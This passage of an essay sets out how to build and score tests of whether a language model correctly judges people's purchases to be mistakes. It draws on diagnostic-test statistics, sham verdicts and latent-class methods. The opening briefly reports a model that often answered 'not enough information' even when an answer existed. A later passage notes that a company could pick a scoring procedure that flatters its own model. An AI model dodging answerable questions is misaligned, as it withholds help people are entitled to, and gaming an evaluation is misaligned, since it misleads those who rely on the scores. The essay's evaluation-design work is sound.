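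Letting the models write and run code didn't help with these questions, because they wrote the same assumption into the code. In a different task, where the models had to connect a series of pairwise preferences, letting them answer that there wasn't enough information worked better. All four then did almost perfectly on the questions that had no definite answer. But on a difficult set of questions that did have one, Claude's accuracy fell from 100% to 33%, because it often said there wasn't enough information.

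Hosseini and colleagues tested whether models detect gaps in a list, but something missing from the list may not be missing from what the person wants. The woman may know exactly how much her parents matter to her but not have said so, in which case the model should ask her. If she has no preference, asking may lead her to make one up.

### What to do when reflection disagrees

Suppose the woman would accept the verdict that staying was a mistake if she thought first about her career, but reject it if she thought first about her parents, and that she would think equally carefully either way.

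Testers could choose one procedure in advance and let it define the right answer. For example, everyone might read the case against their choice first and the case for it second, then wait a week before answering. If this led the woman to accept the verdict, the model would count as right. The advantage is that every verdict gets a score, and different research groups can compare their results.

If a procedure for reflection defines the right answer, the choice of procedure is arbitrary. *Against utilitarianism* quotes an objection by the philosopher David Enoch that explains the problem. We keep a watch's battery charged because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. In the same way, if a week of reading defines what is right for the woman, nobody can justify choosing a week over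 an hour by saying that a week is more accurate. A company testing its own model could then choose a procedure that gave the model a good score.

A more cautious approach is to accept only answers that survive every reasonable procedure. Fumagalli describes a similar rule that the economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed for choices. They consider one option clearly better for a person than a second only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. If the choice varies with circumstances that shouldn't matter, they treat the question as indeterminate, unless a demonstrable mistake explains the variation.

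Neither the verdict that staying was a mistake nor its opposite meets this standard, so the testers would not score the woman's case. They might still be able to score narrower verdicts. For example, she may agree, whichever way she reflects, that she should have asked the employer for more time to decide. Likewise, if someone values a hat at between $10 and $20, paying $30 for it would be a mistake, but paying $15 would not.

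However, if we score only the verdicts that a person upholds under every procedure, there may be few left. If a person had a 90% chance of upholding a verdict under each procedure, independently of the others, they would uphold it under all ten of ten procedures only 35% of the time. The remaining verdicts would mostly concern easy cases, so a model could do well on them and still be unreliable on harder ones. If all the procedures shared a bias, requiring agreement across them would not remove its effects.

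The third possibility is that there is no fact about whether staying was a mistake. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, neither life may be better for that person. The commenter compares this to baldness, where a good definition shouldn't draw a sharp line between two heads with almost the same amount of hair. The verdict on the woman would then be a false alarm, and so would a verdict that leaving would have been a mistake.

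This may be the most accurate description of her case, but it is hard to establish. Her two conclusions might differ because she overlooked something in reaching one of them, such as a contract clause that would have let her work from home for half the year. Telling her that there was no right answer would then hide her mistake from her. Accepting that answer would also give a model an easy way to avoid difficult questions, as Claude did in Hosseini and colleagues' test. But if a test leaves such cases unscored, it won't penalise a model for always taking sides or credit one for recognising an open question.

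## How should a test of error verdicts be designed and scored?

Suppose a budgeting app uses a language model to tell people which of their purchases were mistakes. To measure how often the model is right, researchers recruit 50 people and randomly pick ten of each person's recent spending decisions, 500 in all. One participant has just paid $400 for an exercise bike. The model's verdict is that she made a mistake, because she has already given up on two gym memberships.

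Nobody has an answer key for these decisions. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a study of insurance claims, where any key would have depended on which experts the researchers consulted. Much of what follows comes from medical research, which often faces this problem too. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, cite a finding that about a third of articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard, meaning a method that makes no errors.

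### Ask first, reveal later

The researchers have the model judge all 500 decisions, then seal its verdicts and their own scoring rules until the participants have answered. Otherwise they could drop unfavorable cases or adjust the model after seeing the answers. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) deposited the full design of an experiment in a public archive and timestamped it in the Bitcoin blockchain before the main run.

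Next they ask the woman whether buying the bike was a mistake, before showing her anything, because seeing the machine's verdict first could influence her answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked people to label excerpts from community conversations by theme and compared their labels with GPT-4's using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 output averaged 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

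In diagnostic medicine, this problem is called incorporation bias. The test under evaluation influences the reference standard, so the test looks more accurate than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study that measured how well scans detect blocked or broken brain shunts. The study counted a decision to operate as proof of a fault, but clinicians often use the scan to make that decision, so the scan results were partly being checked against themselves.

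But hiding the verdict may keep the woman from considering something the model detected, which she would accept at once if someone pointed it out. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, the protocol for a trial of bowel scans, describes the same trade-off for panels of doctors, who may misdiagnose patients if they can't see the scans. The panel could form an opinion without the scans, then look at them and revise it. The trial's planners thought this would take too much work on their scale, but researchers could manage it with 50 people. They would keep the woman's answers from before and after she saw the verdict, and score the model mainly on the first.

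### Outcomes, arguments and a second choice

The woman may judge her purchase more harshly if it turns out badly, so the researchers ask their first question within a day or two, before she can know whether she will use the bike. They can also ask her friends or a panel of strangers without ever telling them the outcome.

Testers should withhold the outcome from the model too. Nakayashiki had 11 models write themselves lessons about which of two tools to use, in some cases just after the more reliable tool had failed by chance. When the models read their own lessons from such failures, they chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note, although they could see both tools' full records. The effect was large in some models and small or absent in others, including Claude Opus 5.5. If the woman and the model both learn that the bike is gathering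 dust, they may agree that she made a mistake only because both are judging by the result.

The researchers then give her the best case for buying the bike and the best case against, at equal length and in random order. Someone other than the model being tested should write them, or she will see the model's reasoning too early. Giving her only one argument would be worse than giving her none, since in Humphrey and Kruse's lottery experiment people switched towards the rule or away from it depending on which argument they read. Random order lets the researchers check whether the side she reads first affects her answer.

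After that she can choose again. The researchers offer to collect the bike and refund the full price, which guards against answers that she gives only to be polite or consistent. They collect it themselves because she might otherwise keep an unwanted bike just to avoid the trouble of returning it. A randomly chosen group of participants gets the same offer without reading any arguments, to show how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

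A month later, the researchers ask everyone again, in case the first answer came from a passing mood or the second from an argument that was only briefly persuasive. By now the woman knows how much she has used the bike, so they show her the reasons she wrote down when she bought it and ask separately whether she decided well and whether she is glad she bought it. They can also estimate how much outcomes affect her judgment in general. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a method in which people rate ten decisions and, a week later, rate the same decisions with different outcomes.

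At every stage she can answer "mistake", "not a mistake" or "neither". If she could reasonably have gone either way, forcing her to pick a side creates meaningless disagreements. *Dichotomization of the reference standard* (Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues, 2018) used simulations to show that forcing expert panels into yes-or-no diagnoses can bias estimates of a test's accuracy. Forced choices can also lead researchers to pick the wrong model. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compared ways of choosing a language model to rate other models' output. The model chosen by the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several right answers.

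### Sham verdicts

The researchers show people verdicts only at this stage, and some of the verdicts are fake. For example, they might tell the woman who bought the bike that she did it to keep up with a friend, a reason the model gave for someone else's purchase. People who accept a reason that has nothing to do with them are responding to something other than its truth.

People may well accept a sham verdict. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, showed 238 people invented predictions about how they would invest. In their statistical analysis, favourable predictions credited to an AI had a baseline validity rating of 5.10 out of 7, and unfavourable ones scored 1.19 points lower. Sham verdicts therefore have to match the real ones in tone as well as length and detail. If the real verdicts were mostly reassuring and the shams mostly critical, people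 would prefer the real ones even if the model had no information about them. Merely believing that an AI is involved can also affect people. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, found that people expected to do better at word puzzles when they believed an AI was helping them, although none was.

Suppose participants accept 70% of the real verdicts and 45% of the shams. The 70% alone says little, because people accept nearly half of what the researchers made up. Only the gap of 25 percentage points is evidence that the model knows something about them, and it doesn't mean that 25% of the verdicts are right. Write v for the share of real verdicts that are true and s for the share of true verdicts that people accept. If every sham is false, and people accept the model's false verdicts as readily as they accept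 shams, then

0.70 = vs + 0.45(1 − v), so v = 0.25/(s − 0.45)

The share of the model's verdicts that are true is 45% if people accept every true verdict, but 71% if they accept only 80% of true ones. The researchers therefore need to know roughly how often people reject true verdicts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) similarly argues that when language models classify text, how well one can recover the right answers depends on the gap between how often the model accepts true items and how often it accepts false ones.

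Failures of these assumptions can bias the result in either direction. Some sham verdicts will be true by accident, which narrows the gap and makes the model look worse than it is. The model's wrong verdicts may also be more plausible than the shams, because it has fitted them to the person, which would make it look better than it is.

Participants have to agree in advance to receive some false verdicts, and the researchers must tell them at the end which ones were false. Even so, it would be wrong to give them false verdicts about decisions like buying a house or getting divorced. This is another reason to test on ordinary purchases, though the results may not hold for larger decisions.

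### Why a perfect model would score 77%

Sealing the verdicts makes the participants' answers independent of the model, but they can still be wrong. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI tools that look for infection at the roots of teeth, distinguishes independence from accuracy. A CT scan read by someone who hasn't seen the dental X-ray is independent of that X-ray, but it finds only about 90% of the disease that tissue samples reveal.

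Suppose that 150 of the 500 decisions (30%) really were mistakes. People later regret 105 of these (70%) and 70 of the 350 sound decisions (20%). If the researchers use regret as their reference standard, it will correctly classify 105 mistakes and 280 sound decisions, which is 385 of 500, or 77%. The table shows how four models would do.

| Model | Agreement with regret | Verdicts that are right |
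|---|---|---|
| Always right | 77% | 100% |
| Predicts regret perfectly, including regret about sound decisions | 100% | 77% |
| Right about 90% of mistakes and 90% of sound decisions, with errors unrelated to regret's | 72% | 90% |
| Never calls anything a mistake | 65% | 70% |

The third model's verdicts match regret when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.23 = 0.716 of the time. The third model is right far more often than the second but scores 28 points lower.

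Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, point to the same effect in a 1971 study of computer diagnosis of lung diseases, which made the computer look worse than it was by treating a physician's diagnosis as correct. An imperfect standard may still rank models correctly, as it does the first and third in the table. In simulations, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect standard strongly distorted the difference in accuracy between two tests only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the standard's and the other's did not. This is likely here, because one model may have learned from thousands of people's complaints about their purchases and another from product reviews and prices.

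If the researchers knew how often regret was wrong, they could correct for it. The third model calls 170 decisions mistakes, and on average people regret 101.5 of them. Let h be the number of real mistakes among the 170 and w the number of sound decisions. Then

h + w = 170

0.7h + 0.2w = 101.5

which gives h = 135 and w = 35. The model found 135 of the 150 mistakes, so the correction recovers its true accuracy. For the model that predicts regret perfectly, both right-hand sides are 175, and the answer is h = 280 and w = −105. It can't have found 280 mistakes when there were only 150, so the researchers would know that its errors were not independent of regret's. A model that shared only some of regret's errors could get a believable score that was too high.

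Researchers might estimate the error rates of regret as a sign of a mistake by using purchases that can be proved to be mistakes or not, such as paying twice for the same subscription. But people may recognise that kind of mistake much more reliably than a mistaken purchase of an exercise bike.

### Three imperfect standards

Researchers can sometimes estimate the error rates without knowing any right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this for medical records, including five anaesthetists' ratings of how fit patients were for surgery. The method starts with a guess about each case, such as the majority opinion, and uses these guesses to estimate how often each observer is wrong. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to the more accurate observers, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely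 change. Statisticians call this a latent-class method because the true class of each case is hidden.

Suppose the researchers use regret after a month, informed re-choice and the opinion of a close friend, and set aside the "neither" answers for now. Each standard says yes or no to "mistake", so a decision can produce eight patterns of answers. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 1, which leaves seven quantities that can vary. There are also seven unknowns: the share of decisions that were mistakes (θ), and for each standard, the share of mistakes it detects (d) and the share of sound decisions it wrongly marks (f). If the standards err independently, the share of decisions that all three mark as mistakes is

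θd₁d₂d₃ + (1 − θ)f₁f₂f₃

and each of the other patterns has a similar equation. With only two standards, there are three observable quantities and five unknowns, so the data can't settle the answer. With "neither" as a third answer, three standards are still enough, since they give 26 quantities for 20 unknowns.

A simpler case shows where the information comes from. Suppose each standard is equally accurate about mistakes and sound decisions, and write q for twice its accuracy minus 1, so that q is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Two independent standards then agree (1 + q₁q₂)/2 of the time. If the first and second agree on 74% of decisions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, then

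q₁q₂ = 0.48, q₁q₃ = 0.32 and q₂q₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives q₁² = 0.64. If we take q₁ as 0.8, the first standard is right 90% of the time, the second 80% and the third 70%. The researchers worked out these rates using only how often the standards agree with one another.

Walter and Irwig applied the full method to the readings of three radiologists who had looked for thickened lung linings in the X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. All three saw no thickening in 1,513 of the X-rays, and all three saw thickening in 34. Walter and Irwig estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of these cases. Treating the majority opinion as the truth would have put the miss rates at 15%, 25% and 16%. The estimates were rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because so few of the men had the condition.

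Hui and Walter managed with two standards by using them in two groups with different rates of the condition, which gives six observable quantities for six unknowns. They tried this with two skin tests for tuberculosis in a school district and a sanatorium, where they estimated that 3% and 72% of people were infected. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. In 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proved by growing the bacteria, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

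For spending decisions, the two groups might be people who keep a budget and people who don't. But the method assumes that each standard has the same error rates in both groups, and people who keep budgets may be quicker to feel guilty about sound purchases.

### When the standards make the same mistakes

These methods assume that the standards' errors are independent, given whether the decision was a mistake. Suppose the first standard is independent and 90% accurate, as before. The second and third are each 70% accurate but always give the same answer, perhaps because both rest on the belief that people never use home exercise equipment. Each agrees with the first standard 66% of the time, and they agree with each other 100% of the time. The same calculation now gives q₁² = 0.32 × 0.32/1, so q₁ = 0.32. This makes the best standard appear only 66% accurate and the other two appear perfect.

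With this method, researchers can't tell a mistake that two sources share from agreement about the truth. Walter and Irwig warn that an observer may look less skilled than the others only because the others make the same errors. Four or more standards give more observable quantities than unknowns, so researchers can check whether independence fits the data, but the check may miss a real dependence.

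Adding more language models won't necessarily help. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that models share so much training data and so many training methods that their errors could be related in any way, and that researchers can therefore calculate only a range of possible answers. Asking the same model repeatedly is no better. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found that a model's repeated answers about the same item were strongly correlated. Nor does unanimity show that a panel is right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a common measure of disagreement is zero whether all the judges are right or all are wrong.

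Human standards share errors too. The woman's regret, her second choice and her self-report all come from her, so all three may be wrong if she has never admitted to herself that she dislikes exercise. Some mistakes are also harder to detect than others. If every standard misses the subtle ones, the standards' errors are correlated even though none has influenced another.

Statisticians have developed models that allow for such dependence, but *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* says that researchers should ideally use knowledge of how the tests work to decide which ones are related. Hui and Walter advised combining tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. In the bike example, the researchers might combine her decision about the refund with a friend's private prediction, made before the two discuss it.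 The friend may share some of her illusions, but probably not all.

### Which answer means "mistake"?

Even if the standards are independent, the data fit two opposite accounts. In the simple case above, q₁² = 0.64 means that q₁ could be either 0.8 or −0.8. If it is −0.8, the three standards are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, but they agree with one another just as often as before.

The full method has the same problem. In the spending example, 30% of decisions were mistakes, and people regretted 70% of the mistakes and 20% of the sound decisions. If we swap the labels, 70% of decisions were mistakes, and people regretted 20% of the mistakes and 70% of the sound decisions. Either way, people regretted 35% of their decisions, and if we also swap the labels under the other standards, every pattern of answers is as common as before. So we can't tell from the data whether people tend to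 regret their mistakes or their sound decisions.

Hui and Walter choose between the two solutions by assuming that the established test is positive more often in people who have the disease than in people who don't. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* instead picks the labels that best match the majority's votes. In medicine, researchers can usually defend such an assumption with separate evidence, such as bacteria grown from tuberculosis patients, but no lab test can show whether the bike was a mistake.

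The assumption that people regret mistakes more often than sound choices is therefore normative, of the kind that Mindermann and Armstrong showed any such inference must make, and it has to come from outside the data. Reversing the signs of both their planner and their reward left the predicted behaviour unchanged, just as swapping "mistake" and "not a mistake" leaves the predicted answers unchanged here. The assumption is weak enough that almost everyone would accept it, and making it about one standard is enough to settle the direction of the others.

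### People who disagree with themselves

A model can't match people's answers perfectly if the answers keep changing. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people up to ten times in two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney. People departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time on average when the pair divided opinion. In the larger of the paper's two studies, they hardly ever did so when nearly everyone agreed on the pair. People were also less consistent on pairs they found harder.

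That larger study asked people to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time. Asking the woman "Are you sure?" would therefore reveal much less inconsistency than asking her the original question again a month later. To keep people from repeating an answer they remember, the researchers can mix the question in with others and change the order of the details, as Boerstler and colleagues did.

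Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used people's consistency as a benchmark. They interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had a language model predict their answers to a social survey. Given the interviews and other survey answers, the model was right 72.8% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the model predicted their answers at about 92% of the rate at which they repeated them. However, the interviews and other survey answers didn't improve the model's predictions of choices in games played for real money, which are closer to spending decisions.

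A model can exceed the rate at which people agree with their own earlier answers, although that rate is often called a ceiling. Suppose people have settled views about their purchases, and each yes-or-no answer has an 11% chance of departing from those views at random. Two answers from the same person will agree about 80% of the time. A model that knew the settled views would match any one answer 89% of the time, because only the person's answer would contain random slips. If people are changing their minds, though, there may be no settled view to match, and the researchers should report the early and late answers separately.

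### How common mistakes are

A model's usefulness depends on how often people make mistakes. If 30% of the 500 decisions are mistakes, the model that is right 90% of the time flags 135 real mistakes and 35 sound decisions, so 79% of its error verdicts are right. If only 5% are mistakes, it flags an average of 22.5 real mistakes and 47.5 sound decisions, so about two thirds of its error verdicts are false alarms. Researchers therefore pick the 500 decisions at random, because testing a model only on suspicious-looking purchases would give a result that doesn't apply to everyday shopping.

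Kappa, the measure of agreement that Korom and colleagues used in Penda's clinics, also depends on how common mistakes are. Two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time have a kappa of 0.60 when 30% of decisions are mistakes, but only 0.25 when 5% are. Walter and Irwig prefer to estimate each judge's rates of missed mistakes and false alarms directly.

The test should report those two rates separately for each kind of mistake. A model may be excellent at detecting misread prices and poor at judging whether an exercise bike was worth $400 to its buyer. If most of the 500 decisions involve reading prices, the model's average will hide its poor performance on the other kind.

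An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of people. Suppose the model wrongly flags 5% of sound decisions by 40 of the participants and 30% of those by the other ten, who send much of their income to relatives abroad. The overall rate is 10%, which looks acceptable, but those ten people would repeatedly be told that supporting their families is a mistake.

The 30% is uncertain because that group has only ten people, and treating their 100 decisions as independent would make it look more precise than it is. If the model's errors about the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 500 decisions by 50 people provide about as much information as 180 decisions by 180 different people. The researchers would learn more about small groups by recruiting more people than by asking each person about more purchases.

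The results should report "neither" verdicts separately. The model can earn credit for one when the person also answers "neither" both times, or gives opposite answers after equally careful thought. To discourage a model from using "neither" to avoid hard cases, the researchers also report how often it gives that verdict when the person gave the same definite answer throughout.

### What a false alarm costs

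Most models can give a probability that a decision was a mistake, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the app says anything. Suppose a false alarm does four times as much harm as catching a real mistake does good. If p is the probability of a mistake, speaking up is worthwhile only when

p > 4(1 − p), or p > 0.8

On that scale, the model that is right 90% of the time earns 135 points for the mistakes it finds and loses 140 for its 35 false alarms. Its score of −5 is slightly worse than that of an app that flags nothing. If a stricter threshold reduced its flags to 80 real mistakes and eight false alarms, it would score 48, despite missing nearly half of the mistakes.

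The researchers can't set the threshold from how often people regret flagged purchases alone. People regret 70% of their mistakes and 20% of their sound purchases, so among purchases with a true 80% chance of being a mistake, they would regret only 60% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model whose probabilities were exactly right would therefore look overconfident. The app's makers couldn't solve this by waiting until people regretted 80% of flagged purchases, because even if the model flagged only certain mistakes, people would regret just 70% of them. A model could reach 80% only by learning to predict regret itself, including regret about sound decisions.

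The right weight for false alarms relative to missed errors also depends on what the app does with a verdict. A message asking whether someone meant to pay for the same subscription twice wastes a few seconds if it is wrong, so a low threshold makes sense. Blocking the purchase of the bike would need a much higher threshold. Using the verdict to make a person's choices count less in training, as Horter and colleagues did with simulated ratings, would also need a much higher one, because a person who never sees the verdict can't object to it. A company could choose whichever weight made its model look best, so the researchers should fix the weight for each use before they unseal the verdicts. They should also ask the people who will receive the messages how much a false alarm would bother them.
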